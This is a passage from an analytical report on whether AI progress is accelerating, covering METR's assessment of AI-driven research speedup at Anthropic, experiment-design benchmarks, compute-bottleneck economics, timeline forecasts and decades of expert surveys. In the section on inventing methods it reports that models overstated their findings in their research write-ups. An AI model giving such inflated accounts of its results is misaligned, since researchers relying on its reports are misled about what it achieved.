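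| Capital spending of the five largest companies | 16 months | Steady since 2023, likely to fall |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | 9 months | Lower than in 2023 |
| Compute of leading training runs | 5 months | Steady since 2020, with little data after early 2025 |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 7 months | Likely to fall by 2028 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 4 to 18 months | Unknown |

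Müller's three inputs support weak acceleration, and none shows a sustained rise in its growth rate. Capital spending came closest, with growth of 84 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but one quarter is too short to establish a new trend. Müller is right that computing power for AI has grown faster than Kurzweil's curve, but its growth rate has been roughly constant since 2020, and the growth came mainly from developers spending more.

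They also don't explain why abilities began to improve faster in 2024. Training compute grew at about the same rate before and after that, and growth in the total supply of compute had just slowed. The cause is more likely to be how developers used their compute, such as the shift towards reinforcement learning, or better methods and data. Algorithmic efficiency is the only factor in the formula whose growth could be speeding up undetected, because estimates of its growth rate differ by far more than any plausible change in that rate.

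## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI is speeding up AI research, the gain should appear first in algorithmic efficiency, which outsiders can't measure precisely enough to detect the speedup. The companies that train the leading models have better evidence, because they know how well their unreleased models perform and how much work their researchers delegate to AI.

### What METR found at Anthropic

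From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, examine some of this evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

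METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times.

The published part of the evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR could date unreleased models by the day most employees gained access to them. After October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives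 fitted the data about equally well.

A lasting rise in the slope of such an index is strong acceleration. METR's baseline also begins around April 2024, when Epoch AI's index began rising faster. If both changes are real and the first included Anthropic, the company's progress sped up twice in about 18 months. Two such changes fit a rising growth rate better than one does.

However, the best public scores on Epoch's index rose at a nearly constant pace until September 2026. Unreleased models explain part of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace, but thinks the internal models rule this out. Anthropic had also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, so some of its later gain may have been catching up.

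METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so its scores might be the better guide to its progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026 METR credited AI with roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration, but it called this figure a subjective guess, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. AI was still mostly helping people do research, though staff described early signs of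 it working more independently in some parts of training.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have some basis for criticising the benchmark estimate but almost no way to check the 80 per cent figure.

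### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than more compute or other inputs.

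In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. A private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

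In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the amended filing of 10 November, it said that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because expected progress counts, but the announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's evidence about what had already happened. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

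### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October 2026, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Both figures are far above METR's estimate of a doubling, but they measure different things.

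Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half of it writing code and half choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the 50 hours of coding shrink to 5 and the project takes 55 hours. The project is then 100/55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only double the speed. In general, if AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

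1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Researchers can also change what they do. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. The extra experiments have some value, so the formula may understate the gain, though they are presumably worth less on average than the ones people already thought worth a day or two of work.

Kwa (2026), writing for METR in a personal capacity, argues that growth in code can indicate how much faster research has become. If every project needed a fixed amount of code and half the work were something other than coding, code output could never more than double. An eightfold increase is therefore hard to explain unless researchers are accomplishing considerably more. Assuming that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, Kwa finds that every standard economic model he tried implies that coding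 agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output.

Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is easy to doubt. A reader of Kwa's note said they were testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. If that is typical, much of the extra code goes into abandoned ideas.

Cotra works in the opposite direction, from a doubling of overall progress back to how much faster researchers must improve their methods. Progress in AI comes from both training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double, and Cotra estimates 2 to 3 times as fast. If algorithms supply 40 per cent of the growth in effective compute, as in the middle estimate given earlier, they would have to improve 3.5 times as fast, because the other 60 per cent does not speed up.

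Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling the pace of improvement with the same computing power then takes nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, so the labour must keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimates that roughly ten times as much labour is needed, and notes that the Slack polls gave a similar number.

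The agreement is weak support. METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence, and in May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample and how it framed its questions. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on using a square root. If labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold gain would need only about 4.8 times the labour.

To apply any of these formulas to a real company, researchers need to know which parts of the work AI has taken over. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

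### AI systems as experimenters

Deciding which experiments to run is one of the parts of research that remain slow once coding is fast. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately by dividing the work between two AI agents. The Researcher, the model being tested, designs an experiment and interprets the outcome. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resistant to hostile prompts. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours in total.

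Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same tasks with the same Coder but no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then measured how much computing a model needed to reach a given score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

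Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among the leading models, this efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since (with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months).

That looks like strong acceleration, but the models' final scores show none. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break. The two findings are compatible if the last improvements in a run take the most computing. A slightly better early solution can then save many hours of work without leading to a much better final one. How much the faster trend matters therefore depends on whether an AI company needs to save computing time or to get better results.

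The test also made research easier than it usually is, because every experiment returned a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also poor at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

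### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to develop a training method as good as one that people had recently invented, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent one.

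Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave the central question of each to an AI agent. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may prefer answers that resemble their own. Still, they could recognise a shallow answer better than an overworked reviewer who had never studied the question.

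Models can succeed at choosing experiments and still fail at inventing methods because the tasks differ. In TasteVal, a model could get a high score by adjusting and combining methods from published papers, and after each attempt it learned whether the score had gone up. Someone inventing a method has no list of options to choose from, and an early version of a good idea may perform worse than the established method it will later replace.

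Jaffe and Sherburn's data illustrate the difference. They had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained none either. But the experts didn't invent any components either. 20 per cent of their submissions tuned a known recipe, 72 per cent combined known components and 8 per cent changed a known component. Forty hours on a single chip evidently left little room for invention, so TasteVal alone does not show that people are better at inventing than the models.

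TasteVal also does not test whether models can pick a worthwhile problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers agreed with one another about 77 per cent of the time.

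Much progress in AI comes from tuning and combining existing methods, so AI can speed up research considerably without inventing anything. But if new methods still have to come from people, faster research will use up the existing ideas sooner and the acceleration will fade. The results from tests of invention may also soon be out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are older than the models with the best TasteVal results, and nobody has yet repeated Epoch's test on the newest systems with a method that is new to them.

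### Recent estimates of the returns to research

If AI eventually takes over all AI research, progress will speed up without more chips only if r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, is above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of progress would then happen in less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years of progress would.

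The range is so wide partly because estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ so much. Suppose that cumulative research on AI software doubles once a year. If algorithmic efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, it doubles 0.7 times, so r is 0.7. A threefold improvement gives an r of 1.6, and a tenfold one gives 3.3. Researchers have defended all three growth rates, and only the lowest puts r below the threshold. The amount of research is just as hard to measure, since it depends on how one adds up researchers of different ability and the compute they use.

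Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, conclude that the debate about a software explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They recommend experiments as the best way to improve the evidence. For example, a company could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare how much they discover.

METR's finding doesn't settle the value of r either. Even if r is well below 1, AI can double the speed of research once by taking over part of the work. The growth rate would then rise while AI took over that work and fall afterwards, as further improvements became harder to find.

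Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The model estimates the chance of a "taste-only singularity", in which improving judgement about experiments is enough to keep progress speeding up with a fixed stock of chips. With their trend, that chance rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the result a naive extrapolation. It assumes that judgement improves as fast in large-scale research as it did on small tasks with quick, reliable scores.

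### Would a shortage of compute stop a software explosion?

An r above 1 is enough for an explosion only if more AI researchers can make progress without more chips for their experiments. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments, both set to 1 today and equally important, the speed of research is

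(½Lᵖ + ½Cᵖ)^(1/p), where σ = 1/(1 − p)

For σ = 1 this becomes the square-root rule that Cotra used. The table keeps computing power constant and increases only the labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The first row matches the coding example, in which half the work does not speed up at all. If a company with 1,000 researchers added a million equally good AI ones, its research speed would only about double in the first row but would rise 32-fold in the last. With only ten times the labour, the rows are still fairly close together, so it is hard to tell which is right from evidence at the present stage of automation.

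In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the labour and computing power that four AI companies had used. One version gave about 2.6, which would make an explosion easy. Another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, gave roughly zero, in which case extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra chips.

The dispute is largely about that assumption. People who expect compute to be a bottleneck point out that a method can work on a small model and fail on a large one, so researchers have to test it at close to full scale. The largest models keep growing, and each such test uses a large share of a company's chips. More thinking can't replace the test if nobody can predict its result.

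Davidson and others who expect an explosion answer that better methods reduce the computing that each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments. TasteVal supports this directly, since an AI that needs half the computing to reach the same result has in effect doubled the supply of chips. More thinking can also replace some computing. Making Opus 5.0 generate more text between experiments raised its measured efficiency by a factor of 1.38, although the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes the possibility of no gain.

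Jaffe and Sherburn used one chip at a time, so they could not test whether ideas that work on a small scale also work on a large one. METR had better evidence and, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding counts against a limit as low as the one in the first row, but a limit of 32 would not become apparent for a long time. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding.

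### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2040

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. Earlier, even the author who expected it soonest had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

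The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

The dates make the disagreement look bigger than it is, because replacing AI researchers is a much narrower achievement than automating all work. The most cautious AI Futures author gives a 35 per cent chance that AI will surpass human experts before 2028, while Erdil gives about 20 per cent, allowing one more year. These forecasts differ by roughly a factor of two, though the milestones are not identical.

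The two sides still disagree largely because they expect different things to follow the present speed-up. If faster research produces better AI researchers, who then speed it up again, superintelligence could come very early. Cotra calculates that naively extending this trend implies superintelligence within a year. If instead the doubling came from automating the easiest part of the work, the next doubling would require AI to take over harder parts, such as inventing methods, and could take many years.

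Erdil also doubts that software can advance much faster than hardware. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) he argued that research labour and computing power are complements, so a large number of AI researchers would soon be short of chips. The early dates require either a high elasticity of substitution between the two or efficiency gains large enough to make up for a low one.

Anyone who predicts that AI will soon surpass experts at nearly everything must also assume that gains on well-specified tasks will carry over to other work. METR measured Anthropic's speed mainly on tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to train on. An AI company could automate most of its own research, where a program can score many of the results, and still take much longer to build systems that do the work of a manager, a surgeon or a plumber.

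## What surveys of experts say about the pace of AI

Researchers have polled AI experts about the future of their field since 1972. Almost every poll asked when machines would reach the human level, which only indirectly shows how fast experts expect progress to be. Two experts who both answer 2050 may disagree about the pace, because one expects steady progress until then and the other expects decades of stagnation followed by a breakthrough. A few later surveys also asked whether progress had sped up and whether it might become explosive.

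### Polls before 2011

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult. Müller and Bostrom report the results as 1% for ten years, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These figures add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people, not percentages. If so, the median answer was fifty years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives the same median and notes that it conflicts with the common belief that early predictions were shockingly optimistic.

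Later results depended heavily on the audience. In 2006, 123 people at a Dartmouth College conference voted on when machines would first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41 per cent expected it to take more than 50 years and another 41 per cent said never. Three years later, 21 people answered a similar poll at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance that a machine would pass the Turing test, by conversing like a person, was 2040. Nothing that happened in AI between 2006 and 2009 explains so large a difference, but people who attend AGI conferences tend to believe that AGI is achievable.

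### Sandberg and Bostrom's poll

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled participants at a Future of Humanity Institute conference in January 2011 and reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. They received 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41 per cent. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents estimated the years by which it had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being developed, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress.

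| Chance of human-level machine intelligence | Earliest answer | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The table leaves out people who thought a given probability would never be reached. Two of the 35 considered human-level machine intelligence impossible, and three put the chance that it would ever be achieved between 50 and 90 per cent.

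Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that readers should take the results "with a large grain of salt", because the group was small and self-selected. Sandberg added in a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Anders3, 2011), that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular". He observed that people who answer such surveys seem to share a fairly similar picture of the future.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

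In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups. The first group had attended Müller's 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and were mostly theorists who were often critical of large claims about the field. The second had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. The third was made up of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

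High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) meant a machine that could match or beat an ordinary person in most professions. The table gives each group's median years for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI. The last two columns give the median probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of HLMI.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Far beyond humans within 2 years | Far beyond humans within 30 years |
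|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

AI Impacts attributes the dates 2022, 2040 and 2075 to the most-cited authors, but those dates are the medians for all 170 replies. The most-cited authors gave 2050, rather than 2040, as the date for a 50% chance.

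Participants in the AGI conferences gave 42 per cent of the replies and the earliest date for a 50 per cent chance, which lowered the overall median to 2040. Using the mean instead of the median changes the result even more, to 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raise a mean considerably. Neither figure includes the seven people who said the chance would never reach 50 per cent.

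After Dreyfus refused to take part in their survey, Müller and Bostrom followed up with non-respondents. They got only three answers, too few to show whether sceptics had avoided the survey.

### What the two surveys reveal about speed

Neither questionnaire included a question about whether progress would accelerate. The closest was Müller and Bostrom's about the time from HLMI to superintelligence, and the answers fit several views of the pace. Thirty years is long enough for machines to pass the best humans even if progress slows. Steady progress could even get them there in two years if, as Yudkowsky argued, the human range is a small part of the scale of intelligence.

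Most respondents thought a very fast intelligence explosion, taking two years or less, was unlikely, and the technical groups gave it only 5 per cent. Their median probabilities for thirty years were 50 and 55 per cent, so responses from the AGI conferences did much to raise the headline figure to 75 per cent.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Respondents could choose several from a list that did not include investment. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 per cent. Artificial neural networks, which later produced most of the progress, came fourth with 39.6 per cent. Faster hardware got 37.3 per cent, large datasets 35.5 per cent, and methods still completely unknown 32.5 per cent.

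Müller later attributed most past progress to processors, storage and investment. His respondents were predicting what future progress would need, so both views can be right. Müller also doubted in his lecture that AI could manage without cognitive science, which matches the high score respondents gave it, but developers have since made progress with very little of it.

Almost 18 per cent, about 30 people, answered this question with "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but when asked for dates, only two said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 10 per cent. Some people evidently did not mean the first answer literally.

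In their most modest summary, Müller and Bostrom saw "no compelling reason" to expect progress to "grind to a halt", although they thought it might depend on deep new insights. This supports expecting progress to continue at some rate, but the survey gives no grounds for expecting it to accelerate.

### Whether researchers had seen progress speed up

A direct question about speed appeared in the next large survey. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, or 21 per cent, replied in 2016. Asked whether machine learning had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their career, 67 per cent chose the second half and 10 per cent the first. (A table in the supplement gives 65 and 11 per cent.)

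The median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing about 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. If ability had doubled every year, it would have risen from 1 to 8 in the first three years and from 8 to 64 in the next three, a gain eight times as large. Someone who judged by the size of the gains would have chosen the second half, although the growth rate never changed. The answers are therefore good evidence that researchers saw weak acceleration, but they cannot establish strong acceleration. Recent advances are also easier to remember, a bias that Sandberg suspected in historical data on accelerating change.

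Robin Hanson got the opposite answer from a much smaller group. From about 2012 he informally asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfields had moved towards human abilities in 20 years. About half said between 5 and 10 per cent of the way. Of the six who commented on acceleration, only one had seen any. Hanson's experts were looking back mainly on the years before neural networks took off, so both results could be right, but his sample is too small to be strong evidence.

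Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Most again said the second half of their time in their area had brought more progress than the first. The median time respondents had worked in their area was now five years, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### How much each input had mattered

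The same survey contained the most direct test of expert opinion on Müller's explanation. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if it had received only half as much of a particular input. The inputs were researchers' effort, cheaper computing, work on training datasets, funding and better algorithms.

On average, respondents thought that progress would have slowed most if the cost of computing had fallen less, and least if there had been less research effort or less progress in algorithms. They considered all five inputs important. Grace and colleagues concluded that the fairly even answers are evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

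The comparison also favoured computing, because the supposed reduction was larger for computing than for funding. Respondents were asked to suppose that computing costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. At the 49 per cent yearly improvement that Epoch AI measured, a dollar buys about 54 times as much computing after ten years. Under the question's assumption it would buy only about 7 times as much, a reduction of more than six-sevenths, whereas funding was reduced by half. If respondents noticed the difference, computing should have come out far ahead, but it did not.

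Unusually many people answered 0 or 100 per cent, and Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question. The results reasonably support Müller's claim that computing, data and money all contributed, but they do not support ranking processors far above everything else.

### How likely researchers thought an intelligence explosion was

In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and her co-authors asked about explosive progress. They presented an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and asked respondents how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. They also asked about the years after HLMI, which these surveys defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

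| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

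Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were stable. In 2016, 29 per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21 per cent gave it about even odds, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

The median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion soon after HLMI but took the possibility seriously, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had. The arrival of capable chatbots did not visibly change these answers, but it did bring the expected date of HLMI forward. That date had moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but in 2023 it was 2047.

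Their forecasts for particular tasks moved far less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Researchers who had concluded that AI was generally advancing faster should have moved their dates for most tasks much earlier too. The 13-year change in the HLMI date may therefore reflect a change of mood more than a detailed reassessment.

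### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Most surveys question a new group each time. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. By comparison, the 2016 questionnaire took about 12 minutes.

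The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this would happen, experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

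The experts' answers imply an even chance of AGI by about 2057. The earlier date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80 per cent chance. An overall chance of 50 per cent therefore requires a conditional chance of 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

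The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons are more informative about pace. When the survey opened, the longest 80 per cent time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about 216 days, close to the average since 2019. If the horizon instead doubled about every 130 days, as it has recently, it would reach almost 6 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

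Experts then expected growth to slow sharply. Their median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 means one doubling every two and a half to three years. These dates imply that AI progress was about to become several times slower, though perhaps few experts would have said so outright. Superforecasters expected a milder slowdown, with the horizon reaching 8 hours by 2028.

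Panellists slightly raised their expectations of AI's effect on society. They used a scale on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the same people's answers, so the rise reflects real changes of mind, though 74 per cent of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

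The panel's AGI dates are much later than those in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts that AI will replace the best AI researchers in 2027. The panel answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the autumn's mathematical results, so its members may give earlier dates in the next round.

Researchers may also have changed their views on how fast AI should progress. In 2023, about 35 per cent of respondents to Grace and colleagues said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 per cent chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys' questions are too different to measure any change. If such preferences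 led to a slowdown, they could make forecasts less accurate, because many surveys tell respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts research.

### Why the dates are hard to compare

Several of the surveys contain questions that seem the same but use different definitions. The table also includes a survey from late 2019, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes.

| Asked in | Survey | What machines must do | 50% date | Years ahead |
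|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | Show intelligence at the adult human level | 2022 | 50 |
| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | 28 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | Do every, or almost every, task that people can do | 2060 | 41 |
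| 2022 | Grace and co-authors | As in 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform leading professionals at non-physical work, in the view of most panellists | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

The slightly later dates in 2026 don't necessarily mean that experts have become more pessimistic since 2023, because the definition of AGI changed. The 2026 definition leaves out physical work, which should make the dates earlier. But it requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It also requires most panellists to agree that this has happened, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2040 should give a later date if they think their colleagues will be slow to admit it.

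Questions about what other panellists will think are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after a reader found an error involving such a question, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Who answered these surveys seems to have mattered at least as much as which milestone they were asked about. Toby Walsh suspected that Müller and Bostrom's sample leaned towards AGI enthusiasts, so he used their definition of HLMI in his own survey, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). His AI experts gave a median of 2061 and his robotics experts 2065, over twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's overall median for the same milestone and about the same as the 2016 result for a much harder one. Non-experts, whom Walsh recruited through an online article about a poker program, gave a median of 2039, according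 to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

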